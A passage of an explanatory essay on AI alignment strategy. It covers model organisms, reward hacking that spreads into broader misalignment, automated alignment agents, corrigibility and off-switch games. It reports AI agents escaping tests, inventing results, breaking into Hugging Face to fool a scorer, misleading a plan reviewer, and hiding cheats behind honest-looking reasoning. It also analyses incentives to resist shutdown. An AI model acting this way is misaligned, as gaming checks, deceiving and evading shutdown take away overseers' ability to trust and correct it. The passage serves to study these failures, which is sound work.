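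AI companies have better records of their own agents. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a report on agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or inventing results. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales. One measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user had allowed, and the other measures what it did to conceal this. An agent that openly takes extra computing power would score high on overreach and low on deception, while one that stays within its limits but lies about its results would do the reverse. The distinction is useful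 because reading an agent's reports could reveal the first kind of misbehaviour but not the second.

### Producing failures on purpose

Biologists study mice and fruit flies partly because they are easier to experiment on than people. In alignment research, a *model organism* is an AI model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can study it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued for this research in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), writing that there was hardly any strong empirical evidence about the most worrying failures, such as an AI that gets good results in training in order to pursue a different goal in the real world. A model organism lets researchers experiment on such a failure before it happens by itself. Because they know the flaw, they can check whether a test detects it and whether a treatment removes it.

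The main difficulty is that a failure may reveal more about the researchers than about AI. If they train a model to lie and it then lies, they have learned that training works. One commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* said that experiments aren't very informative if they involve any "spoonfeeding", meaning that the researchers help produce the bad behaviour. That seems too strict. A doctor can test a treatment on a deliberately infected mouse, even though the experiment doesn't show how often mice catch the disease. A later reviewer of the same work doubted that early model organisms were strong evidence about what would happen naturally, but expected more from later ones.

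Another critic compared deliberately building the most dangerous kinds of AI to testing atomic bombs as a way to prepare for nuclear proliferation. The comparison is weak for a small model in a sealed computer but stronger for a highly capable model, which would also be the most informative kind to study.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, suggested that a model organism's flaw should be likely to occur in real systems and catastrophic if it did. The model should acquire the flaw in roughly the way a dangerous AI might, so that findings carry over, and it should be cheap to make. These aims conflict, since the cheapest way to produce a flaw is usually to train for it directly. Researchers also can't compare a model organism with the future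 AI it is supposed to resemble, as biologists can compare a mouse with a human patient, because nobody has seen that AI yet.

### When cheating spreads

One of the most discussed model organisms comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Anthropic published in November 2025. *Reward hacking* means getting a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the program quit before any tests run. No test fails, so the scorer counts the work as a success.

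MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about such tricks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then gave it reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the tricks, which is a case of emergent misalignment. Because nobody had rewarded this other misconduct, the result is more informative than training a model to lie and watching it lie, although the researchers did tell the model how to cheat.

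Ordinary safety training, which used chat-like conversations, made the model behave well in similar conversations but not when it worked as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported three remedies that worked better:

- They could stop the model from cheating in the first place.
- They could make its safety training more varied.
- They could use *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the bad behaviour doesn't spread.

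Inoculation prompting fits the earlier finding that training a model on insecure code didn't lead to broader misbehaviour when users had asked for that code. A model that cheats after its developers forbid it may be learning to defy them. If they have permitted the cheating, it isn't misconduct, so the model is less likely to generalise from it to other misconduct.

The permission may need to be in the instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to give Llama 3.3 70B the same idea by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then practised on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. Training on the documents did not prevent the misalignment from spreading. The difference may be that an instruction is in the model's context whenever it cheats, while a general belief learned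 from earlier documents has less influence at that moment.

Outsiders couldn't check the Anthropic result directly, because they had neither the company's training tasks nor Claude's parameters. Golechha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with four open models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. They wrote about 70,000 documents describing the tricks and used six misalignment tests adapted from the original study.

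All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the instructions described the tricks, even though the instructions also forbade using them. When given only the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Cheating sometimes led to other misconduct, but not consistently. In one of the worst runs, a small Olmo model gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time on average across the six tests. Most of this came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. Its average on the other five tests was about 2.4%.

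Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way, but removed the flaws from the scoring so that the models couldn't cheat. The small Olmo model still became slightly more misaligned, so less of its misconduct can be attributed to cheating. In the two larger models, training on the documents alone increased misalignment, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect.

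Some models also became harder to monitor. When training penalised the larger Olmo model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, it more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then handed in a cheat anyway. Anyone relying on its written reasoning would have missed the cheating. Golechha and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was also why the misconduct spread less under the penalty, since a model that cheats from habit may not be learning anything about its own character.

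In a separate experiment, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to do it in unfamiliar tasks, but didn't become more broadly misaligned. Together, these studies make it likely that cheating can spread to other misconduct, and that whether it does depends on unidentified details of the model and its training. Developers still have good reason to look early for flaws in the scoring of programming tasks and fix them, because these flaws can lead to broader misconduct as well as bad programs.

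### Letting AIs find the repairs

Once researchers can measure a failure, AIs may be able to do much of the work of finding a fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, they chose a small open model that had the problem. Five AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel to fix it.

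Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the outcome and posted it where the other agents could read it. The process lasted up to 48 hours for each failure.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

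share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 81% of the gap on one test and 1% on another, the ordinary average is 41%, but the geometric mean is 9%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

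The agents made progress on all ten failures, and for each one the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, they also reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke it. Using several tests was important because when the agents worked on only one, their methods didn't carry over to others.

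Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents surpassed the best human idea for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test a method and try again, while the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, and giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

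In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best method used only about 2,400 training examples and produced a model that scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. Anthropic's alignment training also has to deal with failures outside these ten, so the result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of that training.

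Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score through random variation. Others copied the format of the tests into their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the study reported as successes came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

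The study's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. An agent needs a score to improve, so it can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed or that happens too rarely to measure. Testing for problems that appear only after days of work would also take far longer than the study's 30-minute experiments. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage Hubinger worries about most. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AIs from those of earlier generations, but such a model could miss a failure with no precedent.

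Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), raise a further problem with research that is hard to check. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the same AI did all ten studies and has a blind spot for that flaw, the chance could still be about 10%. Human researchers share blind spots too, but copies of one AI have the same parameters and training. The repairs that Chen's agents found are less exposed to this problem because separate tests measured whether they worked, although choosing which tests to run still takes judgement.

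### Investigating real incidents

An investigation starts with misconduct that nobody planned and works backwards to its causes. METR wants AI companies to do this for serious incidents and to let independent researchers lead the work or at least review it. Knowing what an agent did is often not enough to prevent a repeat, because the same act can come from different motives.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early reports had assumed that they wanted to steal the test's answers. The investigation also found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated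 to deceive people.

These motives call for different remedies. Better protection for the answers would deal with theft, but an agent that wants to fool the scorer would still have a reason to attack. The finding fits the explanation, also found in DeepMind's list and the experiments on reward hacking, that training can make an AI pursue a score by means its developers never intended. But it doesn't establish how these agents developed their motives. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and Greenblatt notes that their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

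Investigators would need more access to find out where the motive came from. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, search their training data for similar incidents, and retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining is the most convincing of these tests, because if a model stops attacking scorers after being retrained without one set of tasks, those tasks probably helped to cause the problem. But retraining could take weeks or months, and companies may not want outsiders to see so much of how they train their models.

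### Making the worst failures less likely

Studying failures can be useful even if nobody ever builds a friendly AI. Gloor (2016) pointed out in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that a truly good future requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, know which values it should have, know how to give it those values, and avoid many technical mistakes. If any of this goes wrong, the result could range from mildly disappointing to horrific. He proposed that some researchers work on "fail-safe" measures, which would make an AI cause less suffering if people failed to control it.

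He reasoned that avoiding a set of terrible outcomes should be easier than hitting one very specific good one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance of a friendly AI (worth 100), a 60% chance of an indifferent one (worth 0), and a 10% chance of a terrible near miss (worth −1,000). Moving five percentage points from the indifferent outcome to the friendly one raises the expected value by 5, while turning half of the near misses into indifferent outcomes raises it by 50. But if the chance of a near miss were only 0.1%, halving it would add just 0.5. The case for fail-safe research therefore depends on how likely and how bad the worst outcomes are, and nobody has good estimates of either.

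Gloor concluded that, if people lose control of an AI, a goal that is easy to satisfy could be worse than an insatiable one. Gloor compared a paperclip maximiser with a "paperclip protector", an AI whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe. A maximiser aims to turn nearly everything into paperclips, so any computer it builds for another purpose uses material that could have become paperclips. A protector that had taken control of vast resources would have no other use for them, so it might run enormous simulations to look for remote threats to its paperclip. Some of the simulated creatures might be able to suffer, but nobody knows whether they could, so the argument is speculative.

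Gloor suggested several ways to act on this kind of analysis. Researchers could start with the problems that lead to the worst near misses, so that partial progress doesn't produce the most harmful kind of nearly friendly AI. They could also work on whichever type of AI would do the most damage if control failed. Finally, developers could be given a harmless practice goal that is easy to program but still interesting enough to test an AI on. If the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent during the tests, its pursuit of that goal would lead to a tolerable result.

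He also proposed a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the checks would have to work even when the main goal was wrong. They couldn't rely on the AI's own evaluation of its main goal, because the AI would use that same goal to make the evaluation. The designers would have to describe at least some unacceptable outcomes well enough for a machine to recognise them. That is a smaller task than describing everything people value, but a mistake could leave the backup switched off when the main goal has failed.

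## Working out directly what makes an AI friendly

Direct characterisation means trying to define what makes an AI friendly and to derive a design or training method from that definition. This is more ambitious than specifying a backup goal, which requires describing only a few unacceptable outcomes.

A list of correct actions can't define friendliness, because the right action depends on the facts. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want the right and the Sinisters want the left, but both want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Yudkowsky also ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a solution would stop working as the AI improved.

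The traffic dispute is easy to settle because both sides have the same aim, but people often have different aims or don't know what they want.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people were better informed and wiser. His basic example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is really in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions, but it wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky called what Fred wants in this deeper sense his *volition*. *Extrapolating* it means predicting what he would choose under better conditions, which differ from his present ones in four ways:

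- **Knowledge.** Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- **Thinking time.** A person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method after another week of thought.
- **Character.** Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI should give weight to the person Fred wishes he were.
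- **Company.** People change their minds by talking to each other, so the AI should predict how they would develop together.

The AI then acts on the wishes that *cohere*, meaning that many people would strongly agree on them and few would strongly object. This isn't a majority vote, since Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. With invented numbers, 10 people who each care with a strength of 8 have a total of 80, which is more than the total of 60 for 60 people who each care with a strength of 1.

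He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor one to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

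The proposal is partly a response to the complexity of human values. Programmers who gave an AI ten moral principles might choose the wrong ten, and extrapolation could correct such mistakes. If better-informed people would reject extrapolation itself, the AI should replace it with whatever they would prefer.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates this with the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed a superintelligence to give everyone a glorious death in battle. It also argues that people can agree on a method before they agree on the answer. Two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million would each object to an AI that assumed the other's figure, but they might both accept one that worked out the mass from the evidence.

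### Whose wishes count

Any such method has to start with somebody's wishes. Arbital suggests giving equal weight to everyone alive, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals, partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve protection, the AI would protect them anyway. The same reasoning applies to the dead.

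That argument could justify leaving out far more people. If only the AI's developers counted, and on reflection they would care about everyone else, the AI would too. Arbital's answer is that living people can object to being left out, so including all of them is a natural agreement that could prevent a fight over who controls the AI. A commenter on the page doubted this, since a rich person might want votes to follow present influence, and a parent of many children might want future generations to count. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the power of most researchers, investors and regulators, which seems unlikely to win their cooperation.

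Including everyone may also produce a result that the developers would find appalling. Arbital considers a case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would want to own artificial people as slaves. It suggests that the AI act on the result only if the project's contributors, after extrapolation, would approve it. If they would reject it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI would shut down. This is safer than trusting the first result, but it gives the contributors a veto that the original proposal was meant to avoid.

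The rule for combining wishes can be dangerous as well. One idea is to let representatives of different views bargain, and to pick a dictator at random if they fail to agree. A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a serious flaw. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, the random choice is worth this much to an ordinary person:

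0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than an empty future, so the other 99% would do better to give the 1% everything in return for a promise not to create hell. A rule that sounds fair could therefore give the malicious 1% control of the whole future. Yudkowsky accepted this as a decisive reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

Some disagreement is harmless. Arbital says that if people would all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but would never agree on pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from the paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. Turning phrases like "knew more" and "the person he wishes he were" into something a machine can calculate is much harder than handling such disagreement. Checking the result is also risky. Greek programmers who saw no glorious deaths in the output might have overridden it, but if they had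 refused to look, they could have missed a fatal bug.

For these reasons, Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition as a poor target for anyone's first advanced AI and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks. Yudkowsky had said in 2004 that the hardest part of the problem was giving an AI any chosen goal without accidentally giving it a different one that wipes out humanity. He considered choosing a good goal less difficult. His proposal clarifies what ideal friendliness might mean but doesn't include a way to build an AI that has it.

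### The shutdown problem

A badly chosen goal matters less if the AI is corrigible. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to describe this property mathematically. A corrigible AI would let its programmers change it or turn it off, and it wouldn't deceive or manipulate them. It would repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any new AIs it built could be corrected too.

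They concentrated on a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that met five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

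An obvious approach is to score the agent on its work if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does, but it is hard to choose how large the shutdown score should be. Suppose the work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. If shutting down is worth only 2, the agent expects 6 on average. Tricking people into not pressing the button might lower its score by 1, but it would then get 9, so it has a reason to trick them. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15 when it leaves people alone but could get 20 by frightening them into pressing the button.

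A shutdown score of 10 removes both incentives, but only while the work is worth exactly 10. An agent that won the lottery could achieve more by working, and would again have a reason to protect itself from shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore examined *utility indifference*, a technique that Armstrong had proposed. It adds an adjustable bonus to the shutdown score, which depends on the action a that the agent has already taken:

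bonus(a) = E[work score | not pressed, a] − E[shutdown score | pressed, a]

Here E means the average the agent expects. In the example, the bonus is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Tricking people would now reduce its score from 10 to 9. The agent also shuts down properly after a press, because by then nothing it does can change the bonus.

### How indifference fails

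This utility function gives the agent no reason to make sure that other machines obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra effort, which lowers the agent's work score from 10 to 9.9. If the agent skips this step and someone presses the button, the machines keep running and the shutdown score falls to −1,000, but the bonus rises to 1,010, which brings the total back to 10. The agent therefore expects 10 if it leaves out the safety feature and 9.9 if it includes it, so it leaves it out.

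The agent may also want someone to press the button after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the average work score in those cases would be 10. The bonus makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm, as if pressing the button after tails could prevent tails.

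The arm is harmless, but an agent that couldn't reach its own button might plan to do something destructive whenever its work went badly, so that people would press it. The agent might also try to change its programmers if it expected them to shut it down after something it considered very good news.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about consequences might remove the incentive to build the arm. They saw no similarly simple fix for the building site, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent to the button also makes it indifferent to whether the machines stop. Shutdown is also hard to define for an agent in the middle of a complicated job. Switching off all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but safely taking down a half-finished building could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

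They also had doubts about penalizing specific kinds of bad behaviour. An agent penalized for deception might search for ways to mislead people that don't meet the programmers' definition of deception. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator to compete with the heating coil. They thought a good design would give the agent no reason to resist its makers in the first place.

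### The off-switch game

An AI might have a reason of its own to accept correction if it knew that its idea of what people want could be wrong. In an *assistance game*, the AI tries to satisfy a person's wishes but starts out unsure what they are, so it has to learn about them from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game of this kind to study shutdown. A robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

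Suppose the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. If it acts immediately, the average result is 0, and if it switches itself off, the result is always 0. If it waits for a human who judges correctly, the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one:

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, even without a rule about obedience. Being switched off helps the robot by preventing an action it would avoid if it knew more.

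The benefit shrinks if the human makes mistakes or the robot is already fairly sure that its plan is good. Let p be the robot's probability that the plan is good, and let e be the chance that the human makes the wrong choice. Acting is worth 20p − 10 on average, and waiting is worth 10(p − e). The table shows examples.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Chance of human error | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
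|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 10% | 0 | 4 |
| 90% | 0% | 8 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 7 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9 |

When the robot thinks its plan is more likely good than bad, waiting beats acting by 10(1 − p − e), where p is the robot's probability that the plan is good and e is the human's probability of error. So the robot has a reason to wait only if it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the human ever makes mistakes.

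Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that an AI should sometimes override a person. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, for example, shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The danger is an AI that treats competent adults the same way because it is too confident. Programming the AI to be extremely unsure of what people want doesn't solve this, since it would then be of little use to them.

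Later work extended the game to other kinds of error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

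### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

An AI's uncertainty about what people want won't help if its way of finding out is wrong. Soares and colleagues pointed this out before the off-switch game appeared. They imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise everyone's "internal satisfaction", a vague term whose meaning it has to work out from evidence. The programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. Instead, the AI studies whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, without doubting the definition that makes drugs seem like a good idea, and then starts drugging people. It resists when the programmers try to turn it off because, as far as it can tell, being turned off would reduce satisfaction.

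An AI might also learn what it needs to know without deferring to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore concludes that deference depends on how the AI gets information as well as on how unsure it is.

Even an AI with the right goal may have a reason to bypass people if it knows something they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave an example in which an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for deleting the files is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values for both of them, and not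 running it is worth 0:

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks for permission. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because it would be worth +2. The overall average is 1.

The person and the AI can do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the person agrees if the computer has version 2.0 and refuses if it has version 1.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. The best plan sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the AI wants exactly what the person wants and the person makes no mistakes.

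If the AI could tell the person everything it knows, the person could make every decision with no loss. But Garber and colleagues found that the AI sometimes defers less when the two can exchange a limited amount of information, or when the person knows more. A very capable AI will probably know many things it can't easily explain, so these cases may matter more as AI improves.

### Putting deference first

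In the file example, making the AI always ask lowers the shared score by 0.75 points on average. People might accept that loss to keep control, but an AI that only maximises the shared score wouldn't. One solution is to rank safety above everything else, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second. An AI with scores ranked this way would never trade any deference for better results, and would compare plans by their usefulness only if they were equally safe.

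*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses this idea and proves that a small set of scores is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied. One score depends on whether the off switch still works, meaning that if the AI waits and the person says "off", the AI ends up off. According to a review of the field in *The Oversight Game* (2025), the guarantee doesn't require the AI to be unsure what people want, so it would avoid the problem of the overconfident robot.

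But the proof applies to an AI with exactly these scores, and someone still has to produce one. *The Veto Variable* discusses Christiano's suggestion that training an AI with rewards for deferring and penalties for avoiding shutdown might make willingness to accept correction a stable part of its character. Goal misgeneralisation could still prevent this.

### An assistant that doesn't know the plan

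Assistance games have also produced a working AI system, though only in a simple world. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. The game had more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier experiments typically used fewer than 20. The person can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant can't. Each correct change to the building earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

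A standard reinforcement learning method did badly because the assistant mostly guessed wrong at first and learned to avoid losing points by building almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success when they separated predicting from acting. Their assistant predicts what the person will do and which changes will earn points, then uses these predictions to plan ahead.

They tested the assistant with a simulated human on 1,000 building tasks, using houses the assistant hadn't seen in training. Working alone, the simulated human made an average of 200 changes and completed about 71% of the house. With the assistant, the simulated human made 158 changes and the two completed about 80%, of which the assistant built about 27% of the house. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

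The assistant learned from corrections without being told to. In one case it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest. This is a small example of the behaviour the off-switch game predicts, because the assistant treated the objection as information about the goal.

Minecraft makes the problem much easier in other ways. The goal is a definite arrangement of blocks, so a program can check every change against it during training, whereas nobody has a similar plan of what humanity wants. The assistant also learned from many examples of houses, which gave it a good idea of what people tend to build. Laidlaw and colleagues also stress that an assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave, since it might otherwise misread what they do. They argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people,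 because the assistant's score depends on what the person really wants rather than on the person's ratings. However, Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when people can't see everything that matters, an assistant may still have a reason to interfere with what they can see.

### Proving that an AI is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for proving that an AI system meets a safety requirement. The framework needs a precise statement of the requirement, a mathematical model of the world the AI will affect, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the requirement in that model.

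A railway example shows the attraction and the main weakness of this approach. Suppose the requirement is that trains never collide, and in the model any train can stop within 800 metres. An engineer could prove that a controller that always keeps trains 1,000 metres apart will never let them collide. But if wet leaves on the track increase the stopping distance to 1,200 metres, two trains could crash even though the proof contains no error.

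A general-purpose AI would need to meet a far harder requirement, such as never seriously harming anyone. Whoever wrote the requirement would have to decide whether manipulation or financial ruin counts as harm, and the model would have to predict how people, companies and computers respond to whatever the AI does. If there were a 1% chance that the model left out something disastrous, the real risk could still be about 1%, even with a proof that the risk within the model was one in a billion.

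Proving things about AI models themselves is also difficult. No procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do something unsafe. Engineers can get round this by writing programs that are easy to check, but gradient descent doesn't produce networks that are easy to check. Proof therefore looks much more useful for narrow systems with clear requirements than for an AI that has to deal with the whole world.

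Formal research also takes time. MIRI, the institute that published Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal and employed several of *Corrigibility*'s authors, announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerously capable AI. This was mainly a judgement about time, so it doesn't show that the technical problems have no solution. But in 2015 Soares and colleagues already expected that an eventual theory of corrigibility would probably look nothing like their combination of utility functions.

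### Describing good character in plain language

AI companies have taken a less formal approach. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe in ordinary language how the companies' models should behave. Developers can use such a document to write training examples or score a model's answers. They don't have to define honesty mathematically if the model already has the concept, but training still has to make honesty one of the model's goals.

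Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to think that training can instil a whole character without specifying every detail. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described training a model on 90 harmless facts about someone's life and tastes, such as a favourite soup or composer. None mentioned Hitler or politics, but together they matched him. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and express his political views. Evans and his colleagues got a similar effect with American presidents, including the earliest, who appear much less often in training text.

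If a few facts can make a model act like a dictator, a few examples of good conduct might make it act like a decent person. Evans expects that a misaligned model trained to behave very ethically in one narrow area would behave better in other areas too. This would be the counterpart of emergent misalignment, and it would make friendliness easier to specify than the length of a full description suggests.

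But Evans also noted that almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want one particular kind of good behaviour. He described Claude's constitution as about 100 pages of detailed guidance that asks the model to be ethical but also to respond to what users want in different situations. A model could become kinder in general and still fail to strike the intended balance. Developers also need the model to be extremely reliable. If a billion people use a chatbot every month and one in 1,000 of them sees seriously misaligned behaviour, that is a million people a month. Evans therefore thinks companies will still need a long and complicated training process, even if good conduct generalises.

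A description can also miss influences that nobody intended. Qureshi discusses an experiment in which researchers taught a model to prefer owls and then had it generate sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had removed any numbers associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models had developed from the same original model. Companies often train models on text from other models, so a model could pick up traits that are missing from its written description and not recognisable in its training data.

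Evans's team found a subtler problem in Claude. When users asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Telling a model to be objective isn't enough to make it so, and few users would notice the bias, because each sees only one answer.

Developers therefore need ways to check whether a model has the character they described. Researchers can compare a model's internal activity in examples with and without a trait such as sycophancy to find a pattern associated with that trait. They can then strengthen or weaken the pattern, as OpenAI's researchers did with the toxic character. Researchers have also trained language models to describe other models' internal activity in words. These descriptions sometimes reveal information that a model is hiding, but some are made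 up.

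## Which strategy the arguments favour

Developers who want to check whether a model has the character they described have to look for cases in which it doesn't. Even people who start from a definition of friendliness therefore end up studying failures, but they still have to decide how much effort to put into each kind of work. Most of the relevant arguments come from software testing, learning theory or general debates about AI risk. The people who made them were rarely comparing the two strategies, so applying them here takes some extrapolation, often with invented numbers in place of data.

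### Whether a list of failures can cover enough

The main reason to define friendliness rather than list failures is that no list will be complete. But an incomplete list can be good enough if the failures missing from it are very unlikely. The number of missing failures matters less than their probability, just as the number of possible unfriendly goals does in counting arguments.

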